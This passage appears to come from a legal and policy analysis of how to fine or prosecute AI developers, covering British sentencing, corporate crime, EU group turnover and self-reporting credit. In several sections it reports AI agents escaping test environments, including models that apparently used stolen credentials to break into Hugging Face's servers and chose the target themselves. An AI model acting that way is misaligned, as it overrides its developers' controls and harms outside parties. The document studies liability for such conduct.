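For AI, though, the British harm scale would need levels for mass casualties and numerical probabilities, even if experts could only estimate the probabilities roughly. The scale's highest level of seriousness is death, and a breach with a small chance of killing one worker starts in the same category as a breach with a small chance of killing a million people. The number of people at risk can move the second case up a category, which for a deliberate breach by a large company raises the starting point for the fine from £1 million to £2 million. "Low"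 likelihood also covers both a 1 percent chance and a 0.001 percent chance.

A published method for setting fines would fill a gap in all three AI laws. The British descriptions of culpability would need little rewriting. The wording of the "high" level would cover, almost as it stands, a developer that ignored its own engineers' warnings or failed to change its testing after an earlier escape. The rise in fines after 2016 suggests that a general instruction to consider a company's means has little effect until judges have figures to work from.

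The turnover bands are the part least suited to AI developers. California's revenue test of $500 million, or about £375 million, is more than seven times the threshold for the top British table, so every developer that can owe a civil penalty under SB 53 would probably be a very large organisation, for which the tables give no figure. If a judge doubled the top of the highest range, a developer with turnover of £20 billion would pay £20 million, or 0.1 percent of turnover. The maximum fine for the same developer under the EU's AI Act would be £600 million. The Thames Water principle of taking up to a year's profit would allow more than doubling the range, but it gives no figure for a developer that makes a loss. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting starting points for the largest firms as percentages of turnover. This would also answer the Criminal Bar Association's objection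 that some company will always be above the top band.

A conviction carries stigma, and relevant recent convictions substantially increase the next fine. But British courts also convict companies for fairly minor failings. Whirlpool had an excellent safety record and the judge found every mitigating factor in the guideline, yet it was convicted under the same section of the Act as companies that deliberately endanger the public. If every departure from a safety framework were a crime, the public could learn little from a conviction about how badly a developer had behaved.

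The criminal standard of proof would be a serious obstacle in AI cases, where much of the evidence is technical and held by the developer. British health and safety law reduces this difficulty by making the company prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That rule would be valuable for AI, because the developer knows best which tests and safeguards were available and what they would have cost. A legislature could also apply it to civil penalties or administrative fines, where the presumption of innocence is a weaker objection.

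Criminal cases can also be slow. Almost five years passed between the accident at Nestlé's factory and the fine, partly because the company tried to have the case stopped on the ground of delay. A wait that long can double the fine needed to deter a firm, but the guideline does not add interest. It does offer some protection when a firm grows during the delay. The judge used Nestlé's most recent accounts, so a developer that had grown tenfold since its breach could not ask for a fine based on its earlier size.

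## Deciding whether to create a corporate crime

A company can commit a health and safety offence even if no individual is guilty, because the duty falls on the company itself. Most other serious crimes require intent, dishonesty or some other state of mind, so courts need a rule about whose acts and intentions count as the company's. British law avoids this difficulty in two ways that a legislator could copy for AI. It has a homicide offence designed for organisations, and several offences of failing to prevent someone else's crime.

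### The "directing mind" rule

Before 2008, an English court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a "directing mind" was guilty too. The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007) describe this person as a senior individual who could be said to embody the company. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The manslaughter case against its operator, P&O, failed because prosecutors could not add together the failings of several people.

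Prosecutors charged 30 companies under this rule and won eight convictions, all against small firms (Roper, 2022, *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*). Directors often supervise dangerous work in person at small firms but rarely at large ones. US federal law is broader and makes a company guilty of any crime an employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. But a person must still have committed the crime.

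### Corporate manslaughter and its record

Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the breach. Senior management means the people who play a significant part in running, or deciding how to run, the whole organisation or a substantial part of it.

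Prosecutors may combine the failings of several managers, even if none of them is guilty of a crime. A jury may also consider earlier near misses, cost-cutting and failures to follow the organisation's own written procedures, according to the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. An AI developer's failure to follow its own safety framework would be evidence of this kind.

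Roper counted 42 prosecutions for corporate manslaughter and 29 convictions by April 2021. Later cases in Sikand and Briggs's *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)* and Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) bring the total to at least 41 convictions. Of the 29 convicted companies in Roper's count, 25 had turnover of £10 million or less. Only one, CAV Aerospace, had turnover of more than £50 million, and it paid a fine of £600,000. More than half of the 29 have since gone into liquidation or disappeared from the companies register.

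The Act sets no maximum fine. The sentencing guideline gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million, and the range for companies with turnover above £50 million starts at £3 million. The largest fines in the published lists are £2 million.

Large companies escape conviction partly because of the senior management test. Before the Act passed, two parliamentary committees pointed out that a company with one factory would be liable for a fatal failure by the factory's management, while a company with ten factories might not be liable for the same failure at one of them. A large AI developer could similarly argue that the head of a small testing team does not run a substantial part of its business.

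Large organisations can also afford a better defence. An NHS trust charged over a patient's death after a caesarean spent almost £500,000 on its defence, and the judge ruled that it had no case to answer. Some small firms in financial trouble never entered a plea.

The third reason is that prosecutors can bring an easier charge, a health and safety offence, which does not require them to prove what caused the death or what senior managers did. The Health and Safety Executive wins about 92 percent of its cases, compared with 69 percent for corporate manslaughter. In several failed manslaughter cases against large organisations, prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to a safety offence instead.

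Roper thinks these enforcement conditions explain the small number of cases better than the wording of the Act does. Five of the 13 unsuccessful prosecutions were of large or very large organisations, so prosecutors are willing to charge them. Sikand and Briggs put more weight on how hard it is to trace a death to senior managers in a complex organisation. The two explanations are compatible, because prosecutors have more reason to choose the easier charge when manslaughter is harder to prove against a large company. If an AI law offered both a crime and a civil penalty for the same breach, prosecutors would probably use the crime just as rarely.

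### Failing to prevent someone else's crime

A company can be convicted of a failure-to-prevent offence without proof of what its senior managers did. It is guilty if someone acting for it commits a specified crime, unless it had proper procedures to prevent that crime. The offender can be an employee, an agent, a subsidiary or anyone else who performs services for the company.

| Offence | Underlying wrong | Companies covered | Defence |
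|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery (2010 Act) | Bribing someone to win business or an advantage for the company | All | "Adequate" procedures |
| Tax evasion (2017 Act) | Criminally helping someone to evade tax | All | "Reasonable" procedures |
| Fraud (2023 Act, in force since September 2025) | Fraud intended to benefit the company or its clients | Large ones only | "Reasonable" procedures |

The prosecution must prove the underlying crime beyond reasonable doubt, but it need not convict the person who committed it. The company must then prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. It can be liable even if its directors knew nothing about the crime.

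The bribery offence has produced few cases, but some were against very large companies. Petrofac, an oil services company, pleaded guilty in 2021 and had to pay £77 million. Airbus agreed in 2020 to pay the UK €991 million, about 1.4 percent of its turnover, under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution as long as the company meets certain conditions. Prosecutors brought the first charge under the tax offence in 2025, eight years after it came into force, and the fraud offence is too new to have a meaningful record.

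Because most large bribery cases ended in an agreement or a guilty plea, courts have said little about which procedures are good enough. The main contested case concerned Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff. It argued that its simple controls suited a company of its size, but a jury rejected this defence in 2018. By then the company was dormant, so the judge imposed no penalty.

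The sentencing guideline for bribery is closer to the economic theory of deterrence than any of the AI laws. The judge starts from the gross profit the bribe produced, or from the cost the company avoided by not having proper procedures, and multiplies it by between 20 and 400 percent according to culpability. For a gain of £100 million, the highest multiplier gives £400 million, which is what the gain rule requires when the chance of a sanction is one in four. The same formula would work for a developer that saved money by neglecting its safeguards.

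### Crimes by senior managers

Parliament has also replaced much of the old "directing mind" rule. Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The section came into force on 29 June 2026 and extends a rule that Parliament introduced for economic crimes in 2023 to all crimes. Its definition of a senior manager closely follows the one in the corporate manslaughter law.

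Section 250 has no defence of reasonable procedures, so a company with excellent controls is still guilty if a senior manager breaks the law. Kingsley Napley notes that the section adds a second way to convict a company of manslaughter, through a manager who is personally guilty of gross negligence. The section does not cover some crimes committed entirely abroad, but Osborne Clarke describes this exception as limited protection.

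The law firm CMS gives the example of computer misuse, where a manager directs or authorises unauthorised access (CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*). It considers the immediate risk low for most companies, since senior managers rarely commit crimes. The rule has a large gap for AI because it applies only when a senior human manager commits an offence. If a model breaks into a computer system and no manager intended it to, the company has committed no crime under section 250.

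### Drafting an offence for AI

Some published proposals would partly close this gap. In 2022 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, included failure to prevent computer misuse among its options for new corporate offences. Parliament later created the offence of failure to prevent fraud, but not the one for computer misuse. Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argued in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that the law should treat some algorithms as employees. A company that substantially controls an algorithm and benefits from it would be liable for harm the algorithm causes, as if a human employee had caused it.

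A failure-to-prevent offence for severe AI harm might read as follows. The wording and the figures are only an illustration.

1. A developer commits an offence if a model that it is testing or operating does a listed act, and the act causes severe harm or creates a serious risk of it.
2. The listed acts are entering a computer system without its owner's permission, evading the developer's controls, and giving someone substantial help to make a weapon capable of mass casualties.
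3. Severe harm means death or serious injury to ten or more people, or damage of £100 million or more.
4. The developer has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the act.
5. The offence applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

The hardest choice is what should replace the underlying crime. Requiring a human criminal would exclude every case in which a model acts on its own. It would also exclude most misuse, because a customer who uses a model to design a weapon is not acting for the developer. Diamantis's approach includes the model's own acts, but many crimes also require intent or dishonesty, so experts at trial could end up disputing whether a model can intend anything. The draft avoids that dispute by listing acts a court can identify from computer logs and other records.

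The fine has to be larger if the offence requires actual harm. Suppose a developer saves £10 million by leaving out safeguards, and only one escape in a thousand causes severe harm. A fine imposed only when severe harm occurs would have to exceed £10 billion to deter the developer, even if every such case led to a conviction. If the offence also covered serious risk, the fine could be much smaller, but the prosecution would have to prove how likely a disaster was. The draft helps a little by also requiring a listed act, so that no developer is guilty merely because experts think its models are dangerous.

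A court can't judge whether procedures were reasonable only by checking whether the developer followed its own safety framework, since that would reward developers for promising little. The British government publishes guidance on preventing bribery and fraud, which covers matters such as risk assessment, commitment from senior managers, and monitoring. Guidance for AI could be more concrete. It could include isolating dangerous tests from the internet, watching agents while they run, giving someone the authority to stop a test, and investigating earlier escapes before testing again. A regulator would have to update the guidance often, and a court should judge a developer by the version in force at the time.

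The last choice is which developers to include. The fraud offence covers only organisations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A size test makes less sense for AI, since a small firm can train a dangerous model. The draft relies on computing power alone, though a court could consider a firm's size when deciding what was reasonable. The draft does not cover models that other people run after a developer has published the weights. Covering them would require a separate rule about the decision to publish.

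### The Hugging Face attack under each model

*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and apparently chose the target themselves. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited. The table applies British law to these facts, leaving aside for now whether a British court would have jurisdiction.

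| Law | What the prosecution needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter | A death | No offence, because nobody died |
| Senior manager rule | A crime by a senior manager | No offence, unless a manager ordered or authorised the attack |
| Existing failure-to-prevent offences | Bribery, fraud or help with tax evasion by someone acting for OpenAI | No offence |
| Drafted AI offence | A listed act, and severe harm or a serious risk of it | Possible offence, depending on the risk and OpenAI's procedures |

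Corporate manslaughter would be difficult to prove even if the attack had killed someone. If the agents had disabled a British hospital's computers and a patient had died, the prosecution would first have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a patient it had no dealings with, which is far from certain. It would then have to prove that the patient would have survived without OpenAI's gross breach, and that senior managers contributed substantially to that breach. OpenAI could hardly argue that the model's own decision broke the chain of causation, because a model is not a person and English law reserves that argument mainly for the free and deliberate acts of other people.

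Under the drafted offence, the prosecution could easily prove that the models had entered a computer system without permission, but the risk of severe harm would be harder to prove. OpenAI could say that its models were only looking for information to help them complete their test. The prosecution could reply that agents able to break into one company could have broken into a power grid or a hospital, a danger that Booth also raises. A jury would need evidence about what these particular agents were likely to do, and might well not be sure.

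OpenAI's defence would depend on its procedures. It had described the test environment as highly isolated, which helps its case. But if it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, as California's attorney general alleges, it would struggle to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

A British court would also need jurisdiction. The bribery offence covers foreign companies that carry on part of their business in the UK, and under a similar rule OpenAI's London office would probably be enough. Anthropic could face the same charge over the three break-ins it found by reviewing its own tests. A developer that feared prosecution might therefore decide not to carry out such reviews.

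### Whether the offence is worth creating

Supporters of creating a corporate crime can argue that a firm with ample cash may care more about the stigma of a conviction than about a fine. The stigma may matter less to a developer whose customers have few alternatives.

Making the developer prove its defence would help prosecutors, as it does in health and safety cases. It would only partly weaken the presumption of innocence, because the prosecution would still have to prove the listed act and the risk beyond reasonable doubt. But a legislator could place the same burden on developers in civil cases, so this is not a strong reason to create a crime.

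The offence also allows a company to be convicted when nobody can identify a guilty individual, as often happens when many teams each make a small mistake. Critics object that the people responsible then escape punishment while shareholders pay. Health and safety law partly addresses this by making directors and managers guilty too if the company's offence results from their consent, connivance or neglect. Individuals can also be charged separately. In the Greenfeeds case, in which two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed, a senior manager received 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter.

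Opponents also object to convicting a company that intended no harm. This objection is much weaker if careful companies have a defence, because the offence then punishes carelessness. According to the *Explanatory Notes* on corporate manslaughter, there is no liability where an activity had reasonable safeguards and someone died anyway. The drafted offence follows the same principle, but a developer would have to persuade a court that it had taken care, and missing precautions look obvious once something has gone wrong.

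A procedures defence may also encourage paperwork. A developer could write long policies, train its staff in them and change little in its laboratories. Skansen's conviction suggests that juries can reject a defence based on policies that did not work. For AI, a court could ask for records of what monitors detected and how quickly staff responded, which are much harder to produce for show.

A prosecution can fail because causation can't be proved, even when several people have died. After an explosion at a wood mill killed four workers, the judge threw out the corporate manslaughter charge against Wood Treatment because the prosecution could not establish what had caused the explosion, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The company paid £12,000 for a safety offence. An offence based on risk mostly avoids this problem, but it requires the court to estimate the probability of harm, which is uncertain.

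The hardest objection to answer is that authorities are reluctant to prosecute. Corporate manslaughter cases need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, police forces rarely have the expertise, and a failed case is expensive. The law firm SMB expects the use of section 250 to depend heavily on whether prosecutors think a case is in the public interest (*Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived*, 2026). A specialist AI prosecutor would help, but it might have only a few cases in a decade.

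A legislator who wants a corporate crime for AI should copy the failure-to-prevent model rather than corporate manslaughter. Failure-to-prevent offences have been used against companies as large as Airbus, while corporate manslaughter requires a death and is rarely used against large firms. The crime should cover only the gravest failures, such as testing dangerous agents again after ignoring earlier escapes. Administrative fines or civil penalties are better suited to missed reports and ordinary departures from a safety framework.

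## Deciding whose turnover counts and who finally pays

When fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover, the size of the cap depends on whose turnover the regulator uses. Google DeepMind's British company, which earns its income by doing research for the rest of the Alphabet group, reported turnover of about £1.5 billion for 2023. Three percent of that is just under $60 million, while 3 percent of Alphabet's revenue is about $12 billion, some 200 times as much. If the chance of a sanction is one in four, the smaller cap would deter only breaches worth less than about $14 million to the company. The larger cap is well above the $400 million penalty in the earlier example.

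### The undertaking in EU law

EU competition law deals with this problem by fining the "undertaking". The European Court of Justice defines an undertaking as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of finance. Several companies form one undertaking if they act as a single economic unit.

*Akzo Nobel* (2009) settled how the Commission can prove that a parent and its subsidiary are one unit. The Commission had fined four subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group €20.99 million for their part in a cartel and made the parent jointly liable. The court rejected the group's argument that the Commission needed more evidence than a 100 percent shareholding. If a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that it exercises "decisive influence" over it, unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acts independently on the market. The Commission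 does not have to show that the parent took part in the breach.

A minority stake creates no such presumption. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises investors to consider whether their investment is passive or active, how many board seats they hold, and how they influence the company's commercial and strategic decisions. Voting rights can matter more than the amount invested. In 2021 the court upheld Goldman Sachs's joint liability for a cable maker's cartel fine because a Goldman fund had controlled all the voting rights even after selling some of its shares.

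### The ceiling and the actual sum

The European Court of Justice's *Case C-807/21* (2023), the Deutsche Wohnen judgment, applied the idea only to the size of data protection fines. A regulator must follow the GDPR's own rules in deciding whether it may fine a company at all, but it calculates the maximum fine from the turnover of the whole undertaking to which the company belongs. The court relied on recital 150 of the GDPR's preamble, which gives "undertaking" its competition-law meaning. It added that a fine can be effective, proportionate and dissuasive only if it reflects the recipient's real economic capacity.

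The European Court of Justice's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2025) concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. ILVA's turnover was about €241 million, and its group's was about €881 million. Prosecutors wanted a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €201,000), calculated partly from the group's turnover. The trial court fined ILVA 100,000 kroner because only ILVA was on trial and the court found negligence rather than the intent prosecutors had alleged.

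The European court held that the group's turnover sets the maximum fine, but that the actual fine depends on factors such as gravity, duration and fault, and on the recipient's economic capacity, including whether it belongs to a larger undertaking. For ILVA, counting the group's turnover raised the maximum from €20 million to about €35 million, but prosecutors sought only about 1 percent of the lower figure. The Danish High Court later imposed the full 1.5 million kroner they had sought, according to Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025).

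In June 2026 a Berlin court cut Deutsche Wohnen's own fine from €14.5 million to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked on a technical solution (Lauwereys, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, 2026). The regulator had warned the company about its archive before the period of the breach (BlnBDI, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)*, 2026). Both sides could still appeal.

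It can also be hard to tell which companies belong to an undertaking. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* notes that there is no defined test. When the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn in October 2024, it used the turnover of LinkedIn's parent, Microsoft, over LinkedIn's objections, and LinkedIn appealed.

### Whether Article 101 means the group

In the European Commission's official text, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on "providers" of up to 3 percent of "their" worldwide turnover and never uses the word "undertaking". But Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, applies its percentages "if the offender is an undertaking".

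A developer seeking a low ceiling on its fine would argue that legislators deliberately chose different words. The AI Act has no counterpart to recital 150 of the GDPR, which the court relied on in both data protection cases, and courts are reluctant to read penalty provisions broadly. The European Commission's procedural regulation also refers to the "provider".

The Commission would reply that Article 101 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, the same conditions that led the court to consider a group's economic capacity. On the narrow reading, a group could cut its maximum fine from billions of euros to €15 million by putting its model in a subsidiary with few sales. Alphabet's whole turnover would also count under Article 99 for a breach involving a chatbot, but perhaps not for a breach involving the model inside it.

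The Digital Services Act offers a partial precedent. Its clause on fines also refers to a "provider" and "its" turnover, yet the Commission addressed its decision against X to both X and X.AI Holdings, X's parent at the time. In EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), X.AI Holdings asks the EU's General Court to annul the decision, or at least the part addressed to it. Musk has brought his own case, and the US government has asked to intervene in support of him and X (US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026)).

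These cases may not settle the point for AI. The DSA's definition of turnover refers to an undertaking, as Ropes & Gray note, but Article 101 has no such link. The Commission also avoided the most contentious version of the argument. It did not use the revenue of Musk's wider businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that it reached €120 million by adding €45 million, €40 million and €35 million for three separate breaches.

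EU judges would probably accept group turnover under Article 101, because the narrow reading makes avoidance easy. But the developer's argument is reasonable, and with billions of euros at stake, the developer would have good reason to litigate for years. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that defines turnover as the undertaking's turnover.

### Affiliates in American and British law

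California and New York count affiliates' revenue only when deciding which developers can owe a civil penalty. California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. The maximum penalty stays at $1 million per violation whether the group earns $600 million or $400 billion.

New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or has in the past five years, and must renew the statement every two years or when ownership changes. These statements would help the attorney general trace a parent company, but they could omit a body that appoints directors without owning a significant stake.

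*New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) reported that the Act let regulators look behind a corporate structure set up in bad faith and voided contracts shifting liability to someone else. Palfreyman wrote in January, before the March amendment, and Wiley's summary of the final Act mentions neither rule. If both are gone, New York is left with the general American principle that a parent is separate from its subsidiaries, which the law firm Constantine Cannon contrasts with *Akzo Nobel*. Courts can set that principle aside, but the state would normally have to show that the owner dominated the company and used its control to commit a wrong.

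British courts also start with the finances of the company on trial. Under the health and safety guideline, they consider a linked organisation's resources only in exceptional cases, where those resources are available to the offender. In *NPS London* (2019), the Court of Appeal cut a small property consultancy's fine from £370,000 to £50,000. The sentencing judge had treated the consultancy as a large organisation because of its parent. An AI group could exploit this approach by running its most dangerous tests in a small company.

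### Applying the tests to real developers

Google DeepMind is the easiest case because Alphabet owns all of it, so the *Akzo Nobel* presumption would apply. Even the narrow reading might not lower the ceiling much, because Google signed the Code of Practice, sells the Gemini models and earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. The ceiling would fall sharply only if the Commission had to treat DeepMind's own company as the provider.

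The choice matters more for SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. If the AI business earned less than €500 million in its own name, the maximum fine on the narrow reading would be €15 million. Counting SpaceX's revenue instead would raise the maximum to roughly $465 million, based on press estimates of $15 billion to $16 billion for 2025, before the takeover.

When OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation probably still has decisive influence over the Group, because it appoints the directors. Its charitable status would not necessarily stop it from counting as an undertaking, since the European Court of Justice held in 2006 that a foundation can be one if it involves itself in managing a company it controls. But including the Foundation's turnover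 would barely raise the maximum penalty, because the Group earns almost all the revenue.

Naming the Foundation matters more for collecting the money. The California Attorney General treats the two bodies together as "OpenAI" in his complaint. He also includes 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that allows other companies to be added later.

Counting Microsoft's turnover would multiply the maximum fine for OpenAI by more than 20. To count it, the Commission would have to prove that Microsoft steers OpenAI's conduct, but Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. A large computing contract gives Microsoft bargaining power, but that alone is weak evidence of control. Google's minority stake in Anthropic, which came without votes or board seats, would be an even weaker basis for counting Alphabet's turnover.

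Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the company's directors. The Trust could therefore have decisive influence over the company, but it has no sales to add to Anthropic's turnover and little money to pay a fine.

The table uses 2025 revenue where possible. DeepMind's figure is for 2023, Microsoft's is for the year to June 2025, and OpenAI's comes from press reports.

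| Developer | Narrow base | Ceiling | Wide base | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's British company, $1.9 billion | $57 million | Alphabet, $403 billion | $12.1 billion |
| SpaceX's AI business | AI company alone, assumed to be under €500 million | €15 million | SpaceX, about $15.5 billion | $465 million |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, about $13 billion | $390 million | OpenAI Group and Microsoft, about $295 billion | $8.8 billion |

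### Signs that a group is shrinking the base

A group may have good reasons for a complicated structure, such as tax, outside investors or a charitable mission. Regulators should look harder if they find several of these signs together:

- The company that counts as the provider has few staff and little revenue, while a sister company collects the subscriptions.
- The group moved the model or the revenue soon after an incident or a request for information.
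- The provider licenses its model to the rest of the group for far less than an outsider would pay.
- The parent approves model releases and safety tests but maintains that the subsidiary is independent.
- An investor holds just under 5 percent and has a side agreement that gives it vetoes or board seats.
- The provider pays its cash to the parent while an investigation is under way.

Timing is probably the best sign of whether a company reorganised to avoid a fine, because a reorganisation planned years before the breach is unlikely to have had that purpose. Legislators could also make late reorganisations less rewarding by basing the fine on the highest turnover of the past three years instead of the latest figure.

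### Laboratories with little or no revenue

Turnover does not work as a basis for penalties when a laboratory sells nothing. By April 2025, Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but it had no product. A laboratory in that position would owe no civil penalty in California or New York unless it had affiliates with large revenues. In the EU its fine would be capped at €15 million, and it might not count as a provider until it put a model on the market. Yet if skipping a safety test raised its valuation by 1 percent, its owners would gain $320 million.

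The table shows what 3 percent of four possible bases would give for two invented developers.

| Base | New laboratory | 3 percent | Established developer | 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €20 million | €600,000 | €20 billion | €600 million |
| Annual computing spend | €1 billion | €30 million | €25 billion | €750 million |
| Funds raised to date | €3 billion | €90 million | €60 billion | €1.8 billion |
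| Valuation | €30 billion | €900 million | €500 billion | €15 billion |

Valuation comes closest to what the owners stand to gain, but it is the least reliable figure. A private company's valuation usually comes from its last sale of shares, which may be a year old or include special terms that inflate the price. A fine of €900 million would also equal almost a third of all the money the new laboratory had ever raised. Funds raised are easier to verify from share records, but the developer may already have spent the money, and a laboratory funded by its parent may have raised none.

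A developer's computing spend rises with the scale of its work, even before it has customers. Legislators have used this measure before. California's vetoed SB 1047 tied its maximum penalties to the cost of training, and the earlier version of New York's Act that Palfreyman describes applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. But a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would face a lower maximum penalty, and a group that owns its data centres can set the price it charges itself for computing. Much of an established developer's computing spend also goes on serving customers, which has little to do with the risk of a new model.

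A sensible ceiling would be the highest of a fixed sum, a share of group turnover and a share of computing spend. The share of computing spend would have to exceed 3 percent to matter for new laboratories. SB 1047's rates of 10 and 30 percent, applied to the new laboratory's annual computing spend, would give ceilings of €100 million and €300 million. Regulators could still use a rise in valuation as evidence of what the developer gained from the breach.

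### Who bears the cost

Counting a group's turnover does not by itself make the parent pay. ILVA's parent was not a defendant, even though the group's turnover set the maximum fine. If a subsidiary with $50 million in assets owes $400 million, the state may recover very little unless the parent is jointly liable, as in *Akzo Nobel*. An AI law that uses group turnover should therefore also make the controlling parent liable for the fine.

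Insurance could weaken deterrence if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. In England a company generally cannot insure itself against a criminal fine, while the rules on administrative fines vary between EU countries. California's Insurance Code prohibits cover for penalties that the attorney general wins under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI could not pass a penalty in the Hugging Face case on to an insurer. That prohibition does not list SB 53, so cover for SB 53 penalties may depend on California's more general ban on insuring wilful acts, which would not rule out cover for careless ones.

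An indemnity, a contract in which someone else promises to cover a loss, can have the same effect. A parent company's promise to cover its subsidiary's fines does little harm if the parent also controls the subsidiary's safety decisions. An indemnity is more worrying when a developer makes a small testing contractor promise to cover the developer's fines, because the contractor could not pay a large fine and the developer would have less reason to check the tests.

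Tax rules can reduce the real cost of a penalty. If a US company could deduct a $400 million penalty from profits taxed at the federal rate of 21 percent, it would lose only $316 million. Federal law now generally prohibits companies from deducting payments to governments, including foreign ones, over breaches of the law. It makes an exception for restitution and for the cost of coming into compliance, if the order or settlement identifies them as such. Labelling half of a $400 million settlement as compliance costs could save the company $42 million, so officials should resolve the tax treatment before they announce a figure.

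Customers probably pay less of a one-off fine than people often assume. A developer that could earn more by raising its prices would have a reason to do so with or without the fine. Prices are more likely to rise if developers expect regular penalties that grow with their sales, because such penalties work like a tax.

Most of the cost falls on whoever owns the company when the fine becomes known. An early investor who has already sold keeps the gain from the breach, and a developer that is losing money may pay the fine with cash from new investors who had no part in the breach. At OpenAI, part of the cost would fall on a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Based on ownership stakes in October 2025, each $100 million in penalties would reduce the value of the Foundation's holding by about $26 million. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's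 attorney general said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. A large penalty in his current lawsuit would reduce those assets.

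## Setting credit for compliance programs, self-reporting and cooperation

The calculations so far have assumed that the government controls the chance of a sanction. The developer influences it too, because most evidence of a breach is in its own logs and messages. A search like Anthropic's review of its old test runs can only raise the chance of a penalty. To offset that, many regulators and courts offer penalty credit, a lower penalty for a firm that runs a compliance program, reports itself, cooperates or admits the breach.

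### Why a heavier penalty can discourage monitoring

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that this problem can make a penalty of any size fail. She considered a firm that pays the same penalty for every employee's offence that the authorities discover, however hard it tried to prevent the offence. Monitoring saves the firm money by deterring some offences, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. If the second effect is larger, the firm does better by not monitoring, and a heavier penalty strengthens that incentive.

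*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives a numerical example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and each offence has a one in five chance of discovery. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of discovery rises to one in two. If the penalty is $400 million for each offence discovered, a firm without monitoring expects to pay $400 million. A firm with monitoring expects to pay $600 million, plus the cost of monitoring, even though it has prevented two offences.

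Credit can reverse this. If monitoring costs $10 million, the firm in the example will monitor when doing so cuts its penalty per offence by more than 35 percent, to below $260 million.

Credit should go mainly to measures that raise the chance of a sanction, such as recording what agents do, reviewing old runs and reporting escapes. An ordinary penalty already gives developers a reason to take precautions such as isolating a test from the internet, which makes an escape harder without making one easier to prosecute. Arlen and Kraakman favour a high penalty with a reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. These firms would still pay a substantial sum, because complete forgiveness would weaken their reasons to prevent offences and to limit risky work. Credit also makes internal discipline more believable, because engineers have little reason to fear being reported if they know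 that reporting them would hurt their company.

### How large the reduction must be

Suppose a developer has found a breach that nobody else knows about. Let F be the full penalty, p the chance of having to pay it if the developer stays silent, and R the reduced penalty for reporting. Counting only the penalty, it will report if:

R < p × F

If the full penalty is $400 million and a developer thinks it has a 25 percent chance of being caught, self-reporting lowers its expected penalty only if the reduced penalty is below $100 million, a reduction of more than 75 percent. At a 10 percent chance, the reduction must exceed 90 percent. A one-third reduction is enough only if the developer thinks its chance of being caught is above two thirds.

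Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found two advantages in such a scheme. The authorities save the cost of detecting those who report, and those who report face a known sanction instead of an uncertain one. Setting R just below the expected penalty barely weakens deterrence, because a developer planning the breach expects to lose about $100 million either way.

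Completely forgiving developers that report themselves would badly weaken deterrence. A developer could skip an evaluation, gain $100 million, report itself the next day and keep the money. It should therefore still have to give up its gain. If the full penalty follows the gain rule, the expected penalty for staying silent equals the gain, so the gain is the most a developer would be willing to pay to report.

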